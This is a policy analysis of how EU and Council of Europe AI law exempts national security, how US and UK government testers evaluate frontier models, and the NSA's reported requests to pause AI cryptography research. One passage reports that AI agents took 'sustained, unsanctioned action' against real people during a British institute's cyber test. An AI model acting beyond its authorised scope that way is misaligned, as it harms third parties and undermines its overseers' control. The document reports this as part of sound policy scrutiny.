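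Vogiatzoglou points out that the test is harder to apply to a developer. Police and intelligence services both fight terrorism and often work together, and EU law defines public security in much the same terms as national security. A company deciding how to market a system cannot know whether a future threat will be serious enough to meet the test.

Governments responded to the rulings by trying to change the legislation. In February 2021, four months after the judgments, the Council adopted the position that a proposed law on the privacy of communications should exclude national security activities, whoever carried them out. That law never passed, but the AI Act now uses almost the same words. Its exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", which removes the distinction between the state and private companies that the Court had relied on.

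The wording therefore clearly favours the governments. Vogiatzoglou argues that the exclusion conflicts with the Court's case law, which she ranks above the Act because it interprets the treaties. Her argument is defensible, but in the 2020 rulings the Court held that states could not invoke national security to set aside duties that companies already had under an EU directive. It did not hold that the EU must regulate every private company that works for an intelligence service. Legislators are normally free to leave a field unregulated, so the Court is more likely to interpret "exclusively" and "national security" narrowly than to strike the exclusion down.

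Other law still applies to much of the excluded work. If an intelligence service runs face recognition on photographs obtained from an internet company, EU data protection law governs how the company collected the photographs and handed them over. Vogiatzoglou thinks that few systems using Europeans' personal data will escape that law entirely. However, data protection law does not require accuracy or human supervision in the detail that the AI Act does for high-risk systems.

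No case about Article 2(3) had come before the Court when Vogiatzoglou wrote in December 2024. Regulators have also had little occasion to interpret it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, no authority had announced any enforcement of the Act's bans a year after they took effect. The biggest open question is how, in practice, a regulator could check a claim that a system serves only national security. The agency claiming the exclusion holds most of the evidence, and the Act sets out no procedure for resolving such a dispute.

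### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The same governments also negotiated an AI treaty through the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, adopted in May 2024, is the first binding international treaty on AI. It requires states to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI. States must also address the risks from private companies, but they can largely choose how.

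Article 3(2) of the convention allows a state not to apply it to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". This is looser than the AI Act's test, because an activity can be related to national security without serving it exclusively. But the clause is optional, and it presupposes that states respect human rights law and their own democratic institutions. According to the Council of Europe's report on the convention (2024), interference with human rights on national security grounds must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. The report also says that the convention covers ordinary policing and the civilian uses of systems that serve both civilian and security purposes. However, the report is not an authoritative interpretation, so a government could dispute these points.

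Article 3(4) of the Council of Europe's AI convention excludes national defence entirely, in language borrowed from the Council's founding statute of 1949. Babická and Giacomin (2024), in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, object that human rights also apply to the military. The European Convention on Human Rights applies even in wartime, although it lets states suspend some rights. They also point out that technology developed for armies is often put to civilian use later. The exclusion still stands, but an army using AI remains bound by the European Convention.

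The pressure for the national security clause came mainly from the European side. The convention's first draft had covered national security. The Council of the EU's *Draft Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations*, a Czech paper from October 2022, offered governments two versions of the Commission's negotiating instructions. One left national security in the convention. Under the other, the Commission was to have it removed, on the ground that the AI Act also excluded it. The AI Act was still a draft at that point. Governments had written its national security exclusion themselves, and Parliament had not yet taken a position on the Act.

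The Council's November 2022 mandate authorised the Commission to negotiate only on matters that belong exclusively to the EU, according to the text on the legal database Lexaris. Hoxtell (*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, 2025) found in interviews that the Commission had no mandate to include national security, and that the United States at first argued for including it. American officials reasoned that a country such as China could otherwise join the treaty without accepting limits on how its security agencies used AI. They conceded when the EU and other states refused to change their position. Babická and Giacomin also report that the Commission lobbied for the exclusion.

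The United States also insisted on leaving private companies out of the treaty by default, so its position was not generally stricter. Hoxtell credits civil society groups with the reference to human rights in Article 3(2). The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly wanted tighter limits on the use of the clause, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, but the exclusion stayed.

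The convention is not yet in force. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe. Because the EU is not a member, at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from members. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act, which has its own national security exclusion.

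### Frontier models for civilian and military customers

The AI Act distinguishes between models and systems, which is important for frontier AI. A model is the trained network, and a system is a product built around it, such as a chatbot. Companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market have separate duties under the Act. They must document the model, give information to businesses that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the company must also test it for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

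Article 2(3) excludes "AI systems" and does not mention models. Two other exclusions in the same article, for scientific research and for development work before release, cover "AI systems or AI models". A court could conclude that legislators deliberately left models out of the national security exclusion. But legislators may have overlooked them, since the Council's exclusion dates from 2021 and the rules on general-purpose models came later.

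Suppose a company offers a frontier model to the public through an app and also supplies a copy to the Dutch defence ministry, which uses it to analyse intercepted messages. The company has all the duties of a model provider because it also sells the model to the public, and it must make sure the app tells people they are dealing with a machine. The ministry has no duties under the Act when it analyses the messages. But if its personnel office used the same copy to rank applicants for civilian desk jobs, the ministry would struggle to call this a defence purpose, and the rules for high-risk recruitment systems would probably apply once they take effect.

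The law is less clear if the company changes the ministry's copy, for instance by training it to answer questions about weapons that the public version refuses. The modified system is outside the Act because it is a separate product for defence. But the company still has to assess the risks of the underlying model, and Article 2(3) does not settle whether that assessment must include a version that only soldiers can use. It is also unclear whether the company must report incidents involving the ministry's copy. If that copy breaks out of a test network, the cause may be a flaw that the public version shares. A sensible reading would require the company to report the flaw to the Commission but let it withhold details of the military operation, though the ministry could object that even this reveals too much.

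Suppose another company trains a frontier model only for European armed forces. While the company is developing the model, the exclusion for development work already applies. If the company then delivers a finished system, such as a planning assistant for army staff, Article 2(3) clearly excludes that system, even if no ministry ordered it in advance.

If the company delivers only the model and the army's engineers build the system, a literal reading of the Act suggests that the exclusion does not apply, because the company has supplied a general-purpose model commercially and the exclusion does not mention models. The company might then have to give the Commission technical documentation about a military model on request. Governments would reply that the Act leaves their national security powers untouched, and that it makes little sense to exclude a weapon's software but regulate the model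 inside it. They would probably win, at least where the model has no other customers, but no court has decided the question.

Vogiatzoglou doubts that many companies will build AI solely for national security, because the market may be too small to cover the cost of a separate product. Her argument is especially strong for frontier models, which are very expensive to train, so the first example is likely to be more common. A company that does start by selling to armies may later want to sell the same model to hospitals or police forces. It would then have to meet all the Act's requirements, including publishing a summary of the training data, which would be hard to write if the company had kept no records or the data were secret.

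## Who tests frontier models in the United States and the United Kingdom

Government testers in the United States and Britain depend largely on companies choosing to give them access to models. Neither country has a national law comparable to the EU's AI Act, which makes companies test their most powerful models for serious dangers. Britain has kept the work in a civilian institute, which has close ties to the intelligence services but publishes many of its results. The United States began with much the same arrangement, but in June 2026 President Trump gave the decisive role to the NSA, and the civilian testers at CAISI have published little since.

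### CAISI's first years

The Commerce Department created CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 at President Biden's direction. It was part of NIST and could not force anyone to cooperate. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let it examine their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, notes that these agreements left out other frontier developers and did not provide for telling the public about the tests. The institute published some results anyway, reporting jointly with its British counterpart in late 2024 on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

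The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it CAISI in June 2025, dropping the word "safety". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained at the time that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). In the same statement he told CAISI to make sure that commercial AI met national security standards, so much of the institute's work continued.

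CAISI's best-known reports after the renaming were about Chinese models, and American companies had little reason to object to them. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025, on hacking, programming, science and mathematics. It found that the model was the most capable from China so far, but behind the leading American ones.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards, because testers learn little about a model's ability to write attack code if it refuses to try. Testers from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed for work in classified facilities, so the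 intelligence agencies already had a way to examine frontier models through CAISI.

CAISI has a budget of about $15 million this year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that many people rate its technical staff among the best in Washington, but that nobody in government or industry has to act on its findings. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days.

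### Mythos and the contest of May 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic's new model Mythos was unexpectedly good at hacking. It could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, faster than anyone could fix them. Anthropic postponed the general release and gave a preview to about 150 organisations working on cyber defence so that they could start fixing the flaws, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. Other developers were likely to reach the same level soon and might be less careful.

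Mythos alarmed an administration that had come into office dismissing AI safety rules. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes CAISI's May agreements as a sharp change from the earlier policy of fast innovation without guardrails. But officials disagreed about who should do the testing.

In Uren's account of the dispute, Politico reported on Tuesday 5 May, the day of CAISI's announcement, that the administration was considering a government review of models before release. By Thursday the administration was distancing itself from tighter regulation, and on Friday CAISI took its announcement down. The Washington Post then described a sharp split over a plan to give intelligence agencies a bigger role in evaluating models. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku) identifies the two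 sides as Commerce Department officials and national security aides.

This contest is relevant to the prediction that agencies fight rivals for tasks close to their core work, even when little money is at stake. Finding flaws in software is core work for the NSA, and CAISI's whole budget is tiny next to an intelligence agency's, so money is a poor explanation. However, the people named in the press accounts are mostly White House and cabinet officials, such as National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. They may have trusted the NSA's skills, or wanted to take influence away from Commerce. It is not publicly known what the NSA itself asked for in May.

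The draft order that came out of this dispute would have let the government study new models for 90 days before their public release, with the NSA running classified evaluations. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* quotes a former federal official who had seen the draft. The official said that intelligence officials had looked at models before, but with "a lot of hand holding" from the companies, which explained what they expected the model to do. According to the official, the government now felt ready to test models alone.

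Trump said he had cancelled the signing "because I didn't like certain aspects of it" and because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. His former adviser David Sacks, who had opposed the draft, called the 30-day window in the order of 2 June a "game changer", because companies could now comply without delaying their releases. His reaction makes it more likely that the White House shortened the window to satisfy him and other critics. The rewritten order kept the NSA's role, so the companies' allies had evidently cared more about delay than about who would set the threshold.

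### Executive Order 14409 step by step

Section 3 of the order makes three officials jointly responsible for testing: the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War acting through the NSA's director, and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through the director of CISA. They had 60 days to set up a process, which works as follows in the text published by the Federal Register:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark that measures how good a model is at cyber operations, and a threshold above which it becomes a "covered frontier model". They share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may never learn its model's score.
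2. The NSA's director decides whether a model is covered. He must first consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA, and may bring in other defence officials. The Commerce Department is not on this list, although the agencies have to consult it about the process as a whole.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would be covered.
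4. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The government must protect the company's secrets and guard against theft by insiders.
5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who get early access. The aim is to let operators of critical infrastructure find and repair weaknesses before attackers can use the model. Elsewhere the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users.
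6. Nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

The 30-day period in the fourth step ends when the first trusted partners get the model, which can be much earlier than public release. News reports often describe this step incorrectly as a preview 30 days before public release.

Suppose a company has trained a model that can break into simulated corporate networks. It plans to give the model to a group of banks and hospitals on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. Government testers could have it from 1 September, 61 days before the public. Under the May draft, they could have started on 3 August. The testers therefore lose about a month compared with the draft, although the difference between 90 and 30 days is 60 days. They would lose the full 60 days if the company gave the model to everyone on the same day.

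| Step | Can the developer decline? |
|---|---|
| Asking whether the model is covered | Yes |
| Assessment on the classified benchmark | The order gives no right to refuse, but testers need the company's help to examine an unreleased model |
| Designation by the NSA's director | No, and the order provides no appeal |
| Up to 30 days of government access | Yes |
| Choosing trusted partners with the government | Yes |
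| Release to the public | The company needs no permission under the order, but other laws still apply |

Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, summed up the objection in a post that Breaking Defense quotes: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." He is right that a company can't decline the label, but under section 3 the label has no legal consequence of its own, and a company that declines everything after the designation breaks no rule. The label could still hurt the company if customers, insurers or other parts of the government treated it as a warning. The order expressly creates no rights that the company could enforce in court.

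The government may also fail to finish in time. The order contains no procedure for resolving a disagreement if, on 30 September, the testers think the company should hold the model back and the company does not. Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) concludes that the company could apparently release the model despite the government's concerns, but would risk legal and financial retaliation. That risk had become real within two weeks of the order's signing.

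### The ban on foreign access to Anthropic's models

On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department's export control office told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5, the version for the general public with extra safeguards, that week. According to the Brennan Center, another company had apparently warned the office that foreign adversaries could get around the restrictions on finding software flaws. Anthropic took the model offline, probably because it had no quick way of telling which users were foreign.

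The bar on licensing in Order 14409 did not prevent this, because it limits only what officials may do under section 3, and another clause preserves agencies' powers under existing law. A developer can therefore decline to give the NSA access under the voluntary framework and still receive a binding order from Commerce.

A civilian department imposed the harshest measure in this episode under a power it already had, so intelligence agencies did not simply take over from civilians. Transformer, citing Politico, lists seven officials who took part in the discussions, none of whom worked for the NSA or CAISI. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and CAISI's director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, but the tests apparently had little effect on the decision. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then pressed Commerce to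 work with Anthropic on reopening access. CAISI also played a marginal role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

### CAISI stops publishing

Three days before the ban, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government implemented the new order. Cairncross was among those who gave the instruction, according to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI could continue testing and share its findings within the government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

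The order does not require civilian test results to be secret. Officials may have feared that readers would work out the classified threshold by comparing CAISI's published scores with the list of covered models. That would be a reason to withhold some cyber results, but hardly everything.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a 26 June letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser. Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI, but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published results help other researchers, and that CAISI's findings on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models.

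CAISI published again on 23 July, jointly with the British institute, and again on a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. In 41 tasks based on real flaws in Google's Chrome browser, it never ran its own code on the target, while the leading models did so in about 20. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The written findings give the American results only for unnamed groups of models, so the public learned little about any particular American product.

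CAISI's director, Chris Fall, left after three months, and NIST's director stood in for him, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. In November the Associated Press reported that CAISI still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. By then its staff were reporting to the White House, which raised doubts about their independence (story carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). A bill in the House science committee would write CAISI's role into law and allow it $20 million, but would not require anyone to follow its advice.

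### The August framework and the task force

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their 1 August deadline. A White House official confirmed this two days later without describing the contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The White House also declined to release the framework itself, which is unclassified, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. A smaller developer that had not seen it could not know what taking part would involve until officials chose to tell it.

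Keeping the benchmark secret is easier to defend than keeping the framework secret. Publishing test questions can spoil a test, but describing how companies submit a model, who may use it and when the government deletes its copy would give an attacker little help. The promised limits on the government's use of the models are presumably in the framework, so outsiders cannot check whether they are strict.

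On 27 August, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported remarks by the NSA's deputy director, who did not say which companies were taking part. Access to "all" models goes well beyond the order, which provides for access only to those above the threshold. The NSA has a practical reason to want more, since it cannot tell which models are above the threshold until it has examined them. But the remark is also the clearest public evidence of what the NSA itself wants, and it fits the prediction that agencies seek access and authority even without extra money. The order depends on existing funds, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear who would have the resources to build the benchmark.

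On 4 October Trump also put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy across the government. Trump had just announced a voluntary accord under which AI companies would largely police themselves. Clayton leads a task force that Trump called the "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred name for AI. The other members named by the Associated Press were the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the federal personnel office, none of whom comes from the Commerce Department. The task force reports to Trump and Wiles and is supposed to consult consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure companies as well as AI developers.

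VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI "almost certainly" influenced the choice of Clayton. That is plausible, but Clayton is also a lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. That experience suits the task force's early work, which is to use current law to make AI companies behave responsibly, according to *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026). His appointment gives an intelligence official a say over matters far from cyber security, but it does not by itself show that the intelligence agencies asked for that say.

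### Has the NSA slowed the release of models?

On 6 December, VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and "occasionally slows" them. He likened this to a secret regulatory regime. He also wrote that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and that its reasons for keeping this quiet were unclear.

The action against Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and the delay of GPT-5.6 show that the administration has held models back. The only evidence that the NSA has done so is VandeHei's account, and he names neither the models nor his sources. He calls the government's handling of the matter "smart, proactive thinking", so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the NSA's interference.

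The NSA replied two days later that it "is not slowing down advances in technology". In the statement, reported in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026), the agency described its work with the companies as a defence against foreign spies who target their models, research and staff. The NSA was probably responding as much to a related report, that the administration had asked companies to pause research on breaking encryption, as to the one about unreleased models. The denial is also broad enough that an official could ask a company to hold one model back for three weeks and still sincerely believe that the NSA was not slowing technology down.

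If VandeHei is right, companies have been waiting for a clearance they do not legally need. They might do so willingly, because they are concerned about their own models or remember what happened to Anthropic. Either way, rivals, customers and members of Congress cannot find out how long a model waited or whether the NSA treated two companies alike.

### Should the NSA lead?

The first argument for having the NSA test frontier models is its skills. Tens of thousands of people work at its Maryland headquarters, and part of their job is breaking into well-defended systems. CISA might have been an alternative, but the Brennan Center reports that the administration has cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The NSA has mostly escaped such cuts, although it lost its leadership in a political purge in 2025.

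The agency also has secret information about threats. If it knows that a foreign service is trying to break into a certain make of industrial controller, it can test whether a new model would help with the attack. Some secrecy is also useful for technical reasons. Developers can train a model on published test questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes its score a poor measure of its ability.

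These are good reasons to involve the NSA, but they do not show that its director should make the decision. CAISI's agreements already allowed testers from other agencies to take part and work in classified rooms. The NSA could have contributed its secret test questions there while a civilian body set the threshold and published a summary.

The director's authority is also unusually hard to challenge. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. A benchmark might, for instance, overrate a model that is good at puzzles but poor at attacking real networks, and the company would see at most the label. The federation similarly objects that there are no public criteria for choosing the trusted partners, even though a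 bank that gets early access can repair its systems before its competitors.

The NSA both defends networks and spies on foreign ones, which creates a further problem because a model that finds unknown flaws is useful for both. Suppose a tester uses an unreleased model to find a flaw in a router that companies worldwide have installed. The agency's defensive side would want the manufacturer to repair the flaw, while its spying side could exploit it until the repair. The order reduces this danger a little by making the Treasury, rather than the NSA, responsible for a clearinghouse that coordinates repairs, but it does not oblige the NSA to report what it finds during testing. There is no public evidence that the agency has exploited early access in this way, and the undisclosed framework may forbid it.

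Early access creates a security risk whichever agency has it. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details of models and cyber threats in government systems would give hostile states another target. The benchmark would also miss a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon.

The loss of public results seems to be the most serious harm, because it has already happened. Hospitals deciding whether to buy a model and researchers studying whether safeguards are improving can no longer rely on regular reports from the American government's testers. Members of Congress without access to the secret results cannot judge whether the tests justify a stricter law.

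### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government uses its intelligence agencies' expertise and still publishes test results about named models. Like its American counterpart, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) dates from November 2023 and was originally called the AI Safety Institute. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian ministry. In February 2025 the government renamed it and told it to concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and to leave out bias and freedom of speech.

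The new name came with closer ties to the security agencies. The institute set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office and agreed to work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does research for the Ministry of Defence. It also works with GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became its interim director, according to Transformer. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. The institute is therefore not independent of the intelligence agencies, although its minister is responsible for science and technology, not intelligence.

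AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Neither can compel a company to cooperate or to delay a release, but companies do seem to use AISI's work. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. Funding, rather than any feature of the British system, may explain part of this difference.

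Its published results include a set of tests in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a piece of software. On the hardest tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4 per cent of the time and Mythos 68.6 per cent, according to Digital Today. GPT-5.5 solved one problem in under 11 minutes that might have taken a human expert 12 hours. It also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in two of ten attempts, though no model completed a second simulation, of an industrial control system. By the time of the joint report on Kimi K3 in July, the best models were completing the corporate attack in six or seven of ten attempts. Anyone could see from these figures how fast the danger was growing, without the results giving attackers instructions.

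The British institute, AISI, also published tests of two leading Chinese models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It distinguished between single hacking tasks and long attacks that a model has to plan and carry out by itself. The tests matter for public policy because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

In the summer of 2026, AISI reported that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber tests. The NSA's tests could go wrong in the same way because they involve models with similar skills, but an agency running a classified programme would have little reason to tell the people affected.

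The British approach has limits. AISI chooses what to publish, and the public does not know what it passes to GCHQ. AISI also cannot designate models as the NSA director can, so it has never had to defend a threshold against a developer's objections.

The British government's testing depends above all on access to American models. The Brennan Center describes the export-control order of June 2026 as applying to "any foreign national". Unless the order contained an exception that neither government has mentioned, it also shut out the British government's testers.

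## The NSA and AI research on breaking encryption, 2026

Order 14409 lets the NSA examine new models before release if the developer agrees. In the autumn of 2026 the agency reportedly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to stop using AI to look for weaknesses in encryption, a request the order does not provide for. The government, Anthropic and OpenAI have confirmed that AI found such weaknesses. The reports that the NSA made this request and is considering stricter rules come from unnamed sources.

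### Private disclosures and a public warning

The administration and the companies had been discussing the subject privately since the summer, according to VandeHei. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not cracked it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some of this progress became public when OpenAI published more than 300 mathematical results from an internal model, which worried leading cryptographers, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders*.

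The first press report of a halt came on 30 November. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography, according to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*. Chen reportedly warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'*).

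On 2 December the NSA told the operators of national security systems, the networks that carry classified information, to speed up their move to new encryption standards. One reason it gave, in a press release quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), was that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use. The same day the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office jointly said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, backed the call for new standards. British officials then confirmed there was an undisclosed discovery, and also saw no immediate threat.

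The warning was both urgent and reassuring, and many people did not know what to make of it. Wheatley (2026) reports in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* that Bitcoin, which depends on encryption, lost more than 20 per cent of its value. By the Saturday, a US official was telling reporters that people did not need to hoard food (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*).

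That Saturday, 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement (Anthropic 2026). Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They did not mention a pause, but they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This suggests that they were not content with a pause.

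### Who stopped, and when

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research. According to the summary in Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026), the agency also wanted them to confine further work to a small team in close contact with the NSA. Three days later Reuters, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the NSA had also asked Google. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) carries the Reuters report, which is the most detailed account of the pause.

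| Company | Reported halt | Evidence for the date | Public response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October | One of Reuters' two sources | Did not answer Reuters; joint statement silent on a pause |
| Google | November | Reuters' two sources | Did not answer Reuters |
| OpenAI | By late November | Reports of Chen's instruction to staff | Declined to comment on the instruction; joint statement silent on a pause |

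The accounts do not fully agree. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied, while Reuters' sources said that all three had. VandeHei attributes the request to the administration, but Reuters and the Times attribute it to the NSA. Wheatley dates the order to the week of the public warning. That date cannot be right if, as the same article implies, Anthropic stopped in October at the agency's request. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) lists the stories in the order they appeared, and each added a company or a detail to the one before. These successive reports make the outline more credible, though the reporters may have spoken to some of the same people.

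On 8 December the NSA denied that it was slowing technology down and described its work with the companies as "simultaneously advancing research that improves national security", according to Lotz. But DiMolfetta (2026) points out in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. The denial would be literally true if the companies had stopped their own cryptography research while a small team continued it under NSA supervision.

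The best evidence from a named person is a podcast interview with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, released on 6 December. He said the government had "correctly" taken for itself the decision about how such research happens and "who sees what when". Altman did not confirm the pause, but his remarks strongly suggest that OpenAI no longer decides these things alone. Some kind of pause probably took place. The dates are much less certain, especially Anthropic's, which depends on one person's account.

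### What the discoveries affect

Encryption protects everyday things such as bank logins, telephone calls and Wi-Fi networks (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). When a browser connects to a bank, it must first check that it has reached the bank's computer and agree on a secret key with it. Most websites do this with RSA or elliptic curves. Both rely on calculations that are easy to do but, as far as anyone had shown in public, impractical to reverse.

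Cryptographers have long known that a large quantum computer, a machine that exploits quantum physics to solve certain problems quickly, could reverse both, but nobody has built one large enough. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* uses the term for methods designed to withstand such a machine, and NIST has already published standards for several of them. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote that the new weaknesses do not affect these standards, which rest on different mathematics. The weaknesses are in the mathematics of the older methods, so a software patch that keeps the same method would not remove them. Organisations have to replace the method, and they can use the standards originally written to protect against quantum computers.

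Neither the government nor the companies have named the affected methods. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the clues available by 4 December. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the problem might lie in 256-bit elliptic curves. Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he considers reliable that one such curve, P-256, was "broken".

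The NSA's guidance gives some reason to think RSA is more secure. The agency tells operators to remove several methods that the government has not approved, without saying that anyone has broken them. But it also suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot change yet, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The agency would be unlikely to suggest this for classified networks if it thought RSA as a whole had been broken.

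Cryptographers also call an encryption method "broken" when an attack needs fewer steps than it should, even if the attack is still too slow to use. Suppose a method should take 2¹²⁸ steps to defeat and somebody finds an attack that takes 2¹⁰⁰. The attack is about 268 million times faster than it should be, but a computer performing a billion billion steps a second would still need some 40,000 years to carry it out. These figures are invented, since the real ones are secret, but they show how a method can be broken while bank accounts remain safe. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, experts who spoke to Geller (2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to change over quickly.

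Much of the confusion came from different research, a theoretical attack that Anthropic published on 30 November. It targeted problems involving lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The main post-quantum standards are based on these problems. Outside cryptographers judged that the attack did not threaten encryption in use. NIST said it remained confident in the standards, though Anthropic wrote that the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". The new standards are therefore the best replacement available, but they too need further testing by people trying to break them.

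Foreign intelligence services can record encrypted traffic now and read it once they are able to break the encryption. Switching to a new encryption method protects only messages sent after the switch, so timing matters. An executive order of June 2026 set federal agencies deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for converting their most important systems and 2035 for finishing the rest. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to convert their own systems by the middle of 2027.

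### The rules under consideration

Reuters' sources described three proposals that the NSA had shared with AI companies. People in the industry would need American security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. Companies would have to limit customers' ability to use commercial models to find weaknesses in encryption. The NSA would also get a first look at any significant finding from AI-backed code-breaking.

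Suppose a French cryptographer at an American company's London office wants to use an unreleased model to test a new method for signing software. She would need a clearance, which the United States normally grants only to its own citizens. If a cleared American colleague ran the test instead and found a flaw, the NSA would hear of it before the people who maintain the software. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers could have their own work classified and lose access to it. An outside researcher who tried the same test with the commercial model might be refused.

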